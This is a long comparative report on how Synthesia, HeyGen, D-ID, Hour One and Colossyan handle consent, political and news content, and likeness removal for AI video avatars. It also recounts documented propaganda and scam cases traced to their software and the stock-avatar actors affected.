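# Synthesia, HeyGen, D-ID, Hour One and Colossyan: consent checks, content rules and misuse of AI video avatars

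## The five companies and how an avatar video is made

An AI video avatar is a computer-generated likeness of a person that speaks a script. The user types the script, picks a face and a voice, and has a finished video minutes later. Most buyers are businesses that want training films or product demonstrations without paying for cameras, studios and actors. But the same software can make people appear to say things they never said, so Synthesia, HeyGen, D-ID, Hour One and Colossyan, which serve rather different customers, have all had to decide whose face a customer may use and what the avatar may say.

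### Who the companies are

Synthesia was founded in 2017 and is based in London. It is funded by venture investors and sells mainly to large employers. In January 2025 it had more than 60,000 customers, including over 60% of the Fortune 100, according to Lekhi's *Synthesia*, a company profile for Contrary Research. Its revenue rose 94% to $113.2 million in 2025, but it still made a pre-tax loss of $69.9 million, according to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*.

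HeyGen is a Los Angeles company that began in China. Kumakura, in *HeyGen*, another Contrary Research profile, recounts how Joshua Xu and Wayne Liang founded it in Shenzhen in December 2020 under the name Surreal and moved it to the United States in 2022. After American lawmakers scrutinised its Chinese connections, the company asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to US counterparts, and it dissolved the Shenzhen entity in 2023. Its customers run from people working alone to multinationals. Xu (2026), in *HeyGen Doubles to $200M ARR in Eight Months*, claims more than 30 million users and a presence in 85% of the Fortune 100. ("ARR" is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions.)

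D-ID has offices in Tel Aviv and New York and specialises in interactive avatars, which hold a live conversation instead of reading out a fixed script. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying simpleshow, a Berlin maker of explainer videos with about twice as many staff. The companies expected to complete the deal, worth about $60 million, by the end of that year if regulators approved, according to CTech's *D-ID acquires German AI video pioneer simpleshow for $60 million*. simpleshow (2025) said the joint company would keep the D-ID name and serve more than 1,500 large enterprise customers. simpleshow alone had over 1,350 of them, so the total is a poor guide to who was using D-ID's avatars before the deal.

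Colossyan sells to workplace-training teams. When it raised $22 million in February 2024, its founder Kovacs, in *Our $22M Series A raise, and what's next for Colossyan*, named Novartis, Vodafone and Paramount as customers. McKay, in *AI Video Platform Colossyan Raises $22M to Expand Interactive Learning*, calls the company London-based, while a directory entry, Polaris7's *Colossyan*, gives its headquarters as 1209 Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware. Many companies use that building as a legal address, so the directory probably lists where Colossyan is incorporated, not where its staff work. The company was still trading under its own name in June 2026, when it announced a partnership with Rise Up, a European learning platform (Colossyan, 2026).

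Hour One is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2019. Wix, the Israeli website-building company, announced on 23 May 2025 that it had bought Hour One and that the founders and their team would join Wix. The companies did not disclose the price. Hour One had raised $25 million by then, and its customers included Novartis, T-Mobile and Hewlett-Packard, according to Wrobel's *Website builder Wix buys Israeli startup* in The Times of Israel.

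Wix bought Hour One in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone can still buy Hour One's avatar software. Wix did not say in its announcement whether customers could keep using the standalone service. It planned to build the technology into its core platform, according to CTech's *Wix acquires Hour One, accelerating its push into AI-powered digital experiences*. Capterra's software-directory entry, *Hour One*, lists Wix as the vendor and mentions a free trial, but directories can keep entries for products that are no longer sold. Evidence about Hour One's rules and customers is best read as a description of the company before the sale.

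### Three kinds of avatar, two questions about consent

Avatars come in three kinds, and they differ in how much material the customer has to supply.

A stock avatar is a digital copy of a hired actor that every customer of the company can use. The customer supplies only a script. Synthesia advertises more than 230 stock avatars on its web pages, including *Interactive Avatar API*. Hour One offered more than 100 "virtual humans", according to its undated sales page *Turn your ideas into videos with a single text prompt*.

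A custom avatar copies a particular person from footage that the customer supplies or records. Xu says HeyGen's Avatar V model can now reproduce someone's expressions and gestures from a 15-second video.

A photo avatar needs only one still picture. HeyGen released a photo avatar tool, Avatar IV, in April 2025. According to Kumakura, the user uploads a photo and provides a script or an audio file, and the software generates facial movements to match the tone and rhythm of the voice.

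The amount of material required affects how easily someone can be copied without their consent. If a copy takes a studio session, the person has to turn up, which is decent evidence that they agreed. But a stranger can take fifteen seconds of video or a single photograph from a social media page, so the less footage a company's software needs, the more the company has to rely on its consent check.

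Some of these companies' products don't fit neatly into the three kinds. HeyGen lets users generate a face from a written description (Kumakura's example is a climber in a yellow jacket), so there may be no particular person to ask for consent. It also translates existing videos, dubbing them in a voice that imitates the original speaker and adjusting the lips to match. In January 2024, an English version of a Spanish speech by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went viral on X after someone translated it with HeyGen. Millions of people could watch him appear to give the speech in English, although nobody had made an avatar of him in the ordinary sense.

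"Consent" covers two questions, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is whether the person shown agreed to be copied. A company can ask this once, when the customer creates the avatar, and the answer is yes or no. Lekhi reports that Synthesia requires explicit consent from everyone whose likeness or voice it uses, for stock avatars as well as customers' own.

The second is whether a person who did agree accepts what the copy is later made to say. This arises mostly for actors. An actor who spends a day filming for a stock avatar cannot know what thousands of customers will write for it over the following years. The contract may rule out certain subjects, but someone at the company then has to apply that exclusion to each new script without the actor's involvement. Even a flawless consent check does not help this actor, who depends on careful script review. That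 review would not help a woman whose face a customer has stolen for a harmless shoe advertisement.

Withdrawing an avatar does not necessarily remove the videos already made with it. In July and August 2025, HeyGen retired four stock avatars, named Anna, Emylee, Lwandile and Burak. Customers could no longer make new videos with them and had to replace them in unfinished drafts. Avi, who wrote HeyGen's help-centre notice, explained that users could still share and download finished videos. Avi gave no reason for the removals, so they are not evidence that any of the four actors objected.

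### One script, from sign-up to publication

A hypothetical customer, Dana, writes this script: "Good evening. The city council voted tonight to close the Eastgate clinic. Patients should collect their records by Friday." Dana may work for the clinic and be passing on real news, or she may have made the news up to frighten people, and the script would be the same either way.

Dana first needs an account, and the company can check the customer at sign-up. How much it learns depends on the plan. HeyGen advertises its newer Avatar 6 model as "Free to start. No credit card needed", and Synthesia also has a free plan. On plans like these, a company may know little more about Dana than her email address. If her employer buys a corporate subscription through a sales team, the avatar company has a contract, a billing address and someone to call.

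Next, Dana chooses a presenter. If she picks a stock avatar, the company has no new likeness to check because the actor has already agreed. If she uploads a clip of the local newsreader instead, the company can require proof that the newsreader agreed before it builds the avatar. Each company's written rules determine how it checks consent and for which kinds of avatar.

The customer's part of the process is mostly entering a script, selecting or creating an avatar, and clicking to generate the footage, as SiliconANGLE (2024) described Colossyan's software. One model then turns the text into speech and another animates the face to match the audio, which is how Lekhi describes Synthesia's system. In May 2025, a one-minute Synthesia video took between nine and fifteen minutes to produce.

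A company can review the script after the user types it and before the video is rendered, and refuse to make the video if the script breaks its rules. This is moderation at the point of creation. It is attractive because text is quick to scan and the public hasn't seen anything yet. However, it can achieve little alone, as Dana's script shows. A human or automated reviewer can see that her nineteen words imitate a news bulletin, but can't tell from them whether the council voted. The company can ban news-style content altogether, trust Dana, or check whether the vote happened, which is slow.

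When a company checks a video also affects what it catches. Microsoft, whose cloud services Hour One used, described how videos were made on Hour One's Reals platform. A language model could draft the text from the user's prompt, the system rendered a first version, and the user could then swap the presenter, rewrite the words and change the background before the final render. A company that checked only the first draft would miss any later changes. Recorded audio, which HeyGen's Avatar IV accepts in place of a script, has to be transcribed before a company can scan it as text. Interactive avatars, which D-ID specialises in and which HeyGen and Synthesia also sell, have no finished script to check because their words are generated during the conversation. The company therefore has to restrict the system that produces the answers or monitor its output live.

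Finally, Dana downloads the file and posts it. From then on, the company can only act on complaints. It can close her account and delete the copy on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that other people have already saved and reposted. Someone also has to establish that the company's software made the video. A visible watermark makes this attribution easy. HeyGen put a fairly large one on free videos when it launched in 2022, mainly as advertising. Customers who paid for its $99-a-month developer plan got videos without one, according to Kumakura.

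### What a refusal costs

Each of these checks costs money and drives away some customers, and how much a company loses depends on who its customers are. About 70% of Synthesia's revenue comes from enterprise deals, according to a 2025 estimate in *Synthesia*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Synthesia therefore loses almost nothing when it turns away someone on a $29 monthly plan who wants a political video, but it could lose a lot by accepting. Customers share stock avatars, so the same face might appear in the political video and in a bank's compliance course, which would concern the bank's lawyers. On its website, for instance in *Introducing Syren*, Synthesia markets to training, human resources, sales, marketing and IT departments, few of which need videos about elections.

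HeyGen's revenue is spread over far more users than Synthesia's. Dividing its $200 million of recurring revenue by its 30 million users gives about $7 per user per year. The same calculation for Synthesia, using 2025 revenue and the million-plus users it advertises, gives at most about $113. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the dates and revenue measures differ and a "user" may be anyone who ever signed up, but the gap is more than tenfold, which allows for a lot of error. Seven dollars pays for a few minutes of a human reviewer's time, so HeyGen can't afford close human review of every customer. An identity check at sign-up would also put off many people who only came to try a free video.

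Refusals could also reduce the word-of-mouth publicity that Xu credits for much of HeyGen's growth. A creator who comments on current affairs for a living is the kind of customer who would run into a ban on news-style content and complain to an audience.

None of this proves that Synthesia behaves well or HeyGen badly. HeyGen also has corporate customers that misuse could embarrass, and Synthesia's free plan is open to strangers too. Dependence on large contracts can also weaken enforcement, since a company has reason to overlook violations by a large customer. D-ID and Colossyan are probably more like Synthesia, but the evidence is mostly the well-known customers they choose to publicise, and those lists leave out small accounts.

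Unlike the other four companies, Hour One sought news publishers as customers. Its sales page offered virtual news studios with the promise "Distribute breaking news video faster than anyone else", and one customer, DeFiance Media, used its avatars to present a bulletin every two hours. Hour One would have had to give up paying customers if it had banned news-style content, while Colossyan, with its training courses, would have lost almost nothing.

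## What the companies' rules say about consent, politics and news

The five companies publish their rules in different forms. Synthesia has help-centre articles on dozens of sensitive subjects, while D-ID relies mostly on a short ethics pledge. Hour One's pages are snapshots from shortly before and after Wix bought it. In the table, "not found" means that none of the company's known public documents covers the point.

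| Company | Main documents and dates | Consent step for a custom avatar | Who compares the faces | Photo avatars | Politics and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia | Acceptable use policy, undated, online November 2026; policy update, 1 April 2026 | Separate verification recording | Software and human moderators (photo avatars) | Consent video with spoken passcode | Needs an enterprise plan and a custom avatar |
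| HeyGen | Moderation policy dated 25 July 2024, online November 2026; biometric notice, 5 May 2026 | Live statement with spoken code | Software; in 2024 HeyGen said humans reviewed every case | Recorded consent step not found | Bans political content; separate rule on news not found |
| D-ID | Pledge, January 2024 (website) and June 2024 (PDF); consent help page, undated | Webcam statement with spoken passcode | Software | Not found | No "fake news purposes" (website); no knowing licence to political parties (PDF) |
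| Colossyan | Terms, 19 December 2024; acceptable use policy, 25 July 2025; enterprise terms, 9 March 2026 | Customer promises to have consent; recorded step not found | Not found | One photo is enough; recorded step not found | No political advertising, political statements by avatars or television broadcasting |
| Hour One | Ethics page, online December 2024; help page, online September 2025 | Actors sign a contract; step for other people not found | Not found | Not found | No political or divisive use of actors; rule on news not found |

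### Proving that someone agreed

D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* describes the check step by step. The person giving consent records a statement by webcam and reads aloud an on-screen passcode. Software transcribes the recording to check the words, compares the face with the one in the customer's footage, and uses another company's tool to compare the voices. The customer can't upload a ready-made file. The passcode is the main safeguard, because even hours of old footage of a newsreader wouldn't show her reading it aloud.

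D-ID saves the consent recording to the customer's account and lets the customer reuse it for later avatars. If an employee agrees to one avatar for a training course, the customer could apparently make another avatar of her later without asking her.

HeyGen's consent check is much the same. In September 2023, the company already asked customers for a consent video along with two minutes of footage, according to Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023). HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* now requires a live recording for every avatar made from video. If the avatar is of somebody else, that person can scan a QR code and record the statement on their own phone. At the end they read out a four-letter code. HeyGen rejects recordings in which an AI-generated avatar reads the statement, according to its *Video avatar creation error codes*.

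Enterprise customers can skip the live recording and upload the statement as a file. This is convenient for a company that has already filmed its chief executive in a studio, but it makes it harder to prove that the recording is recent.

It is less clear how much of HeyGen's checking humans do. In October 2024, after a scam that used its chief executive's face, HeyGen told Boing Boing (2024) that its safeguards included live video consent, changing verbal passcodes and "rapid human review of all avatar verifications". HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024, last updated May 2026) describes an automated comparison between the face in the footage and the face in the verification recording, and its section on European privacy rights offers human review on request. HeyGen staff may still look at every case, but the company doesn't promise that in the notice.

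An outside account gives some confirmation that these steps exist. In *Creating Your Human Avatar*, a Carleton College page, Hurlbert describes making avatars with HeyGen and D-ID and having to read a statement on webcam for both. He was copying his own face, so his experience doesn't show how the checks handle dishonest users.

Synthesia also takes two submissions, a sample of the person and a separate verification recording, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Its written rules for photo avatars are much more detailed, and no less strict than those for video. Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires the person in the photo to record a video in which they say that they understand what the copy can do and read out a passcode. Moderators check that the face in the video matches the photo, and may reject the request if the person seems confused or coerced.

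Colossyan mostly relies on the customer's word that consent was given. Under its *Terms of Service* (2024), a customer who uploads someone else's picture or footage promises to have all the necessary consents. In *Custom Avatars*, Colossyan also requires explicit consent and argues that it can only make an avatar of someone who agrees to a filming session, because it needs footage of that person reading a special script. That may be true of its studio avatars, but the same page offers an avatar made in under a minute from a single uploaded photo, which requires no filming session.

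When Colossyan launched these quick avatars in October 2024, it announced age detection and a block on copying public figures, Training Industry (2024) reported. Human moderators review whatever the software flags, according to Colossyan's *Ensuring the ethical and safe use of AI*. These checks help protect children and celebrities, but offer no obvious protection to an unknown adult whose picture a customer has copied from LinkedIn. Colossyan's public pages don't describe a consent step, though the product may have one.

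Hour One's actors signed a contract covering the use of their likeness, and its *Ethics* required "express permission" from anyone who appeared in a video. Customers could also create an avatar with a phone app. For these avatars, Hour One's *Security, Moderation, and Ethics* lists forbidden images, including nudity and violence but not other people's faces.

### Photos, invented faces and the "deepfake maker"

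HeyGen's live recording requirement applies to avatars made from video. HeyGen's *Video Avatars API* treats photo avatars as a separate product, and HeyGen's public pages describe no recorded statement for them. There may still be some check, since HeyGen's biometric notice mentions images as well as footage. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) bans any avatar of a real person, including one made from a photo, without that person's explicit consent. However, it makes the customer responsible for having that consent, and warns that HeyGen's automated checks "do not establish that every voice or use has been verified or authorized".

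HeyGen's advertising is hard to reconcile with this rule. The company promotes a "deepfake maker" to which visitors upload one photo of the face to replace and another of the face to use. It promises good results from "almost any clear image" and offers to let other software order the videos automatically and in bulk. It also says professionals use its custom avatars to recreate public figures and dead people for museums and live events. Further down, it says all avatar creation requires consent, but it does not describe when the person in the second photo would give it.

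The two can be partly reconciled. A museum can get permission from an estate, and a marketing team can use its own presenter. The page may also exist mainly to attract people who search Google for "deepfake", a popular term. But the page invites strangers to upload a face, and a photo alone can't show that its subject agreed.

Faces that customers design using AI pose a different problem for Synthesia, because a customer could steer the design towards a real person. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, writes in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* (2026) that the company increasingly relies on the outside suppliers of its image models, alongside its own controls, to block such attempts. Part of Synthesia's consent protection therefore depends on how well other companies' filters work.

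### Getting a likeness removed

HeyGen has the broadest removal rule. A person can ask its moderation team to take down content that shows them, and the customer must also remove it wherever they have published it. HeyGen promises people in Europe that it will destroy their face data within 60 days of the avatar's deletion. It says it trains models on footage only with consent and never for enterprise customers, but it may not be able to undo training it has already done.

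At Synthesia, the complainant has to email a link to the video and evidence that it shows them. Under the *Content Integrity Policy*, the company decides whether the complaint qualifies and then asks the customer for a written response. If the customer won't act, Synthesia judges the video against its own rules. The policy sets no deadline. Colossyan accepts deletion requests by email and promises to answer within the legal time limit, according to its *Our Privacy Policy*. But it refers people using an employer's enterprise account to the employer's privacy notice, so a worker who objects to her avatar may first have to ask the employer that wanted it. The known public rules of D-ID and Hour One include no removal procedure.

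### Consent for the dead

A consent check that requires people to read out a passcode can't be used for someone who has died. D-ID faced this problem in 2021, when it animated five murdered victims for *Listen to My Voice*, an Israeli campaign against domestic violence. One avatar begins, "I was Michal Sela," and names the husband who killed her in 2019, as The Algemeiner's *‘I Was Murdered’* (2021) reported. D-ID got consent from the victims' families and developed the scripts with them, according to *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims*, a case study by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on synthetic media.

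There is a good case for the campaign. It aimed to persuade women in danger to seek help, the families took part, and the avatars said the women had been murdered, so they were unlikely to mislead viewers into thinking the women were alive. But the families could only guess what the women would have wanted to say, and to whom. The usual approach of asking the next of kin is also harder to apply to domestic murders, because the closest legal relative may be the killer.

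*The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025), a study of comments on the campaign, found that most commenters supported the use of deepfakes because of the cause and the force of the message. Some misunderstood the technology, and some worried about the women's autonomy. Commenters are not a representative sample of viewers, and their approval can't replace the consent of the women shown.

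D-ID supplied the technology for Deep Nostalgia, a tool from the genealogy company MyHeritage that animates old family photographs. In *How We Got To Our Ethics Pledge*, D-ID acknowledges that dead people can't consent, but argues that the social good of connecting people with their families outweighed this. That may explain a condition in its *Pledge for the ethical use of synthetic media* (2024), where D-ID promises to work hard to ensure that customers obtain third-party consent "if so required". D-ID doesn't say whether this means required by law, by contract or by D-ID itself.

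Synthesia's current rules would have barred the campaign because they prohibit all avatars of dead people. HeyGen requires documented authorisation and its own written approval to clone a dead person's voice, but sets out no equivalent procedure for the face.

### Would they accept Dana's bulletin?

Dana's script reported that the city council had voted to close the Eastgate clinic. The five companies have different rules for a script like this, and only some of those rules depend on whether the vote took place.

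At Synthesia, Dana would need an enterprise plan and a custom avatar. *Disagreeable Content*, a Synthesia help page by Diaz-Gomes, requires both for current events, political opinion, campaign material and satire. No customer may make false news. An enterprise customer can use a stock avatar for internal company news, so the clinic could perhaps use one to give its own staff the news. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* also lets a stock avatar present news or politics if Synthesia agrees in writing.

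HeyGen bans political opinions, campaigning and "content related to political matters". It has no specific rule against news, but the ban surely covers a news report about a council vote. It also applies to custom avatars and has no exception for enterprise customers, so HeyGen's written rules are stricter than Synthesia's. The translated Milei speech that went viral in January 2024, six months before the date on HeyGen's policy, would break the rule today.

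Colossyan would also turn Dana down. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits political advertising and election misinformation. It also bars avatars from making any statement of fact or opinion about politics, which rules out even a true report of the vote.

D-ID's rules on politics and news depend on which version of its pledge applies. In the January 2024 version on its website, D-ID says it will strive to keep its technology from being used for "fake news purposes", but doesn't mention political parties. In a PDF version from June 2024, D-ID (2024) promises not to knowingly license its platform to political parties, but drops the line about fake news. Neither version would stop Dana from reporting a real vote. The promise about parties restricts who the customer is, not the video's content, so a lobbying group or a friendly consultant could make the same video that a party couldn't.

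Hour One's contracts banned "divisive, religious, political" uses of its actors, but its sales team offered virtual studios for breaking news. Under those contracts, customers could use the actors only for news that wasn't divisive, religious or political, such as weather or football. Hour One also required every video to disclose that it was computer-generated, according to its ethics page, but only recommended this on its help page.

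### How Synthesia's rules changed

Propaganda videos featuring Synthesia's avatars drew attention in 2023. By July 2024, the company had tightened its rules so that only news organisations with an enterprise subscription could make news content, according to GZERO Media (2024). By May 2025, it limited both political and news-like content to enterprise customers using custom avatars that had gone through security checks, according to *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025).

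In April 2026 Synthesia relaxed its moderation, at least for ordinary customers. Voica acknowledged that the company had deliberately made its automated filters strict and that they had blocked some harmless videos. A customer whose video failed review could lose access to the whole project, including earlier versions. Synthesia now lets customers edit and resubmit rejected videos, and applies looser rules to custom avatars than to stock ones.

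One part of Synthesia's current policy is surprisingly weak in protecting the actors behind its stock avatars. The policy forbids customers from implying that an actor personally holds a political view or has a medical condition, but allows it on enterprise plans. Its ban on misleading impersonation also covers only "non-enterprise Service plans". Other clauses, such as those on fraud and defamation, still apply to enterprise customers, and Synthesia's help pages bar stock avatars from giving patient testimonials on any plan. Where the policy requires written consent for political content, customers need it from Synthesia rather than the actor.

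### What broad bans also stop

Rules this broad also affect journalists, campaigners and people who are telling the truth. HeyGen's wording would cover a neutral video explaining how to register to vote. According to Voica's 2025 post, Synthesia carefully reviews even a notice telling warehouse staff to take care when travelling because of reported bad weather. News organisations also have good uses for synthetic faces. The BBC has used AI face swapping to hide interviewees' identities, a case listed in Partnership on AI's *PAI celebrates 1 year anniversary of synthetic media framework*.

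Synthesia's rules make it hard for victims of stalking or sexual harassment to speak anonymously. Taylor's help page *Safety* allows personal testimony on these subjects only with custom avatars, which traditionally showed the customer's own face. The AI-designed faces that Synthesia now offers could solve this problem. Synthesia's *Impersonation* already accepts them for satire and tributes involving public figures, though Taylor's older page mentions only studio and personal avatars.

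Synthesia replies that it sells a business tool. "We're not a marketplace of ideas," Voica told GZERO Media, adding that the company didn't need to hold philosophical debates about what counts as misinformation. This argument has some merit, since a reporter whom Synthesia turns away can still use a camera, and a private company doesn't have to host everyone's politics. HeyGen and Colossyan have not published a comparable defence of their bans.

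But the reply doesn't justify where Synthesia draws the line. An enterprise contract identifies the customer but doesn't show that the customer is truthful, and a state broadcaster can afford such a contract more easily than a two-person local newspaper.

The companies may not always apply their rules as written. Colossyan's policy also bars avatars from stating facts about race, gender or sexuality, yet the company sells compliance training, and a course on workplace discrimination would seem to need such facts. Colossyan must either overlook the clause or read it much more narrowly than it is worded. Under its standard terms, it may monitor customers' content but has no obligation to, and HeyGen says only that it "may" use automated tools to flag violations. These documents show what each company promises and what it may refuse, but not how often it refuses anything.

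## Misuse that has been traced to these companies

Videos found in circulation show what a company allowed, if someone can establish whose software made them. Three cases from late 2022 and early 2023 have been firmly traced to Synthesia's software. The evidence linking videos to HeyGen is good in one case, indirect in another and disputed in a third. Much less is known about who wrote the scripts.

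### Synthesia's actors as propagandists

In January 2023, videos spread on WhatsApp in which people who appeared to be American urged the people of Burkina Faso to support Ibrahim Traoré, who had seized power in a coup the previous September. "My name is Alisha and I'm a Pan-Africanist," one of them said. Lauren Blanchard, an Africa specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, shared that video on Twitter. A second clip, with several avatars reading the same script, appeared on Facebook on 23 January.

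Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that both clips came from Synthesia. The company said it had identified and banned the customer, but wouldn't name them. The attribution is strong because Synthesia had its own customer records and a clear interest in denying the connection. Some Twitter users blamed the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, without evidence.

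Nobody knows how many people saw the videos on WhatsApp, or how many believed them. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, told Vice she would be surprised if anyone fell for them. But Ibrahima Maiga, a supporter of the regime who had posted the Facebook clip, said he hadn't known it was AI-generated. He appears to have deleted it soon after Vice contacted him.

The case was especially awkward for Synthesia because one of the same avatars had appeared in the company's own promotional material, telling viewers that human moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation". Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, said the scripts contained no explicit language and that moderators needed a deep understanding of the context to catch them. That explains why a filter for explicit language would miss them, but Synthesia's terms at the time banned all political content. An appeal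 to support "the authorities of the transition" is plainly political, so a reviewer could have rejected it without knowing anything about Burkina Faso.

The "Wolf News" videos were older but became known slightly later. Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, found them while following Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network of spam accounts, and published its findings in February 2023. Each of the two videos had a presenter and the logo of a news outlet that probably didn't exist. One attacked the American government over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States.

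Graphika's researchers first took the presenters for paid actors, according to its report *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. They then ran a reverse image search and found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos, including an advertisement for freight brokers in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both faces were on Synthesia's website, listed as "Anna" and "Jason". Graphika concluded that the videos were "almost certainly" made with Synthesia's software. Riparbelli largely confirmed this when he said that the customers had broken Synthesia's terms and that their accounts had been suspended, as reported in The New York Times' *The People Onscreen Are Fake. The Disinformation Is Real* (2023).

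Neither Wolf News video had more than 300 views when Graphika reviewed them. The case mattered mainly as a precedent, because Graphika had never before seen a state-aligned campaign use video of invented people, and a Synthesia subscription cost only about $30 a month. Meta deleted at least one of the accounts involved. Riparbelli took "full responsibility" for what happened on Synthesia's platform, but told The New York Times that his four-person moderation team would struggle to recognise this sort of misinformation. Anna also appeared in one of the Burkina Faso videos, so the same woman's face was used for two unrelated political causes within about three months.

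Venezuela's "House of News" reached far more people. The YouTube channel appeared in February 2023 with five videos in English, subtitled in Spanish. In one, an avatar called Noah asks whether the country is really as ruined as the media claim. About half of that video shows a phone while someone describes holiday packages in Spanish, yet it had 270,000 views when Vice reported on it. Another, with more than 100,000 views, accused the opposition politician Juan Guaidó of spending $150 million. Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) puts the channel's total at nearly 716,000 views.

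Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan group whose name means "fake news hunters", first drew attention to the channel. The group's director, Adrián González, said the videos gained credibility when minor pro-government personalities shared them as praise from the foreign press and state television presenters then played them directly from Twitter. He thought the clumsy English did little damage because the intended audience was Venezuelan and didn't notice it.

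Synthesia at first wouldn't tell Vice whether the videos broke its rules. Shortly after the article came out, it announced that it had banned the customer and was urgently reviewing its moderation. It also reported the channel to YouTube, which removed it, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

The Venezuelan government's role is much less certain than Synthesia's. *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023), by the private intelligence firm Nisos, concluded that a marketing specialist in Venezuela had probably run the channel. House of News had used the same wording as a video about a baseball tournament that he had published several days earlier. His employer had held contracts with a state mining company, but Nisos found no direct tie between the channel and the government, which denied having one. Misbar describes the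 channel as the work of the state broadcaster, which goes beyond this evidence. Nisos also judged that House of News had little influence. That may be right despite the view counts, since a view doesn't show that anyone was persuaded.

### What the actors had agreed to

The actors behind these stock avatars had agreed to be copied, but not to the scripts.

In October 2024, The Guardian published interviews with several of the models. Mark Torres, a creative director in London, had just seen one of the clips for the first time. "I have never felt so violated and vulnerable," he said, according to Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*. He complained that his image was promoting military rule in a country he hadn't known existed. Synthesia had banned the customer behind the Burkina Faso videos about 20 months earlier, so it seems nobody had shown Torres the footage in all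 that time.

Connor Yeates, an actor whose avatar also promoted Traoré, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he was offered the work. He signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for 4,600 euros, according to AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms... and regretted it* (2025).

Before the Venezuelan propaganda videos featuring his avatar appeared, Dan Dewhirst had worried about the scope of his 2021 contract and consulted his agent, his union and lawyers, according to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political*. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm, Finds His Face Used* reports that Synthesia assured actors that nobody would misuse their likenesses. Dewhirst told The Guardian that he may have lost clients and that the episode had badly damaged his mental health.

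It is less clear what the actors' contracts let Synthesia's customers do. Futurism and AFP reported fees and durations but didn't quote any clause about politics. Synthesia said in its defence that it explains its terms of service and safeguards to actors before they start. If so, the actors were relying largely on Synthesia to enforce its rules against customers. The propaganda broke those rules but may not have breached the actors' contracts.

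Contracts elsewhere in the industry can leave actors with little power to object to how their avatars are used. Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold a company called MCM the right to use his avatar for a year for $1,000. His contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to be from the future and predicted disasters, which the contract allowed. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar presented as a surgeon and a gynaecologist in videos selling dubious cures. He told AFP that his contract prevented him from getting the videos taken down. AFP doesn't connect either man's avatar to any of the five companies.

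In April 2025 Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, told AFP that a few videos had got through partly because of a "gap in our enforcement". The gap covered propaganda, exaggerated claims, and material that was accurate but polarising. This is a better explanation than Riparbelli's in 2023, because Voica conceded that moderators weren't fully applying the existing ban on politics.

### HeyGen and the borrowed faces

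Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania, had been posting YouTube videos about mental health for a few months when followers told her they had seen her on Chinese social media. Dozens of videos on Douyin and Bilibili presented her as a Russian called Natasha, Anna or Grace, who spoke Chinese and wanted a Chinese husband. Most of the accounts that posted them sent viewers to shops selling supposedly Russian goods. Many commenters believed the Russian woman was real.

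There is good evidence linking some of the Bilibili videos to HeyGen, but not all of them. Some carried HeyGen's watermark, according to IMI's *AI-generated clone of a Ukrainian blogger advertises Russian goods in China*. In another, a user demonstrated HeyGen with a clip of Loiek. Someone could forge a watermark, but a person selling Russian sweets would have little obvious reason to do so. The videos without a watermark could have come from other software. Boing Boing quoted a reader who said that HeyGen itself had made the deepfake and put Loiek in "thousands" of propaganda videos. The reader confused the company with its customers, and IMI describes only dozens of videos.

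After Loiek and her followers complained, the Chinese platforms removed about a dozen accounts. HeyGen's rules already required her consent, and it isn't clear how the people who cloned her got around them.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has one entry under HeyGen's name. It covers four women whose faces scammers used in advertisements and propaganda: Loiek, Michel Janse, Shadé Zahrai and Carrie Williams. The entry also lists ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, and doesn't identify which company's tools made which video. Followers warned Janse about a commercial that used her likeness, according to a Washington Post report that the database reproduces.

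The evidence is weaker for advertisements for a language-learning app in which people claimed to have mastered French or Chinese within weeks. The journalist Sophia Smith Galer found that someone had used an app to clone real people without their knowledge. Describing her investigation in *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent*, Voica (2024) wrote that the advertiser had "likely" used a platform made by a Chinese company that had changed its name four times in three years.

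Voica didn't name the company, but he said the same platform had produced the videos of Loiek. Some of those carried HeyGen's watermark, so he probably meant HeyGen. However, this inference starts from a claim worded as "likely", and Voica works for HeyGen's competitor. He also wrote that the company had no measures to prevent unauthorised cloning, although HeyGen was already asking for a consent video in September 2023. He may have thought the check too weak to count, been wrong about it, or meant another company. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the advertisements were made with HeyGen. Their audience is unknown, as is any reply from HeyGen about them.

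In the third case, a YouTube video posted on 27 September 2024 showed a man with the face of HeyGen's chief executive, Joshua Xu. He introduced himself as "Chao", a developer, and offered to show viewers how to build an automated cryptocurrency trader with ChatGPT. Boing Boing warned that the instructions led to malware that steals from digital wallets. Serrano reported in *Scammers Are Using the Face of the CEO of HeyGen* that the video had more than 209,000 views within about three weeks. View counts on a scam video may be inflated, and there is no public figure for how many people lost money.

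Boing Boing first reported that someone had cloned Xu on his own company's website. HeyGen replied on 26 October that the video "was not created using HeyGen's platform", and that it had reported the video to YouTube, which had taken it down. HeyGen had an interest in denying that its platform was used, but it was the only party that could check its records.

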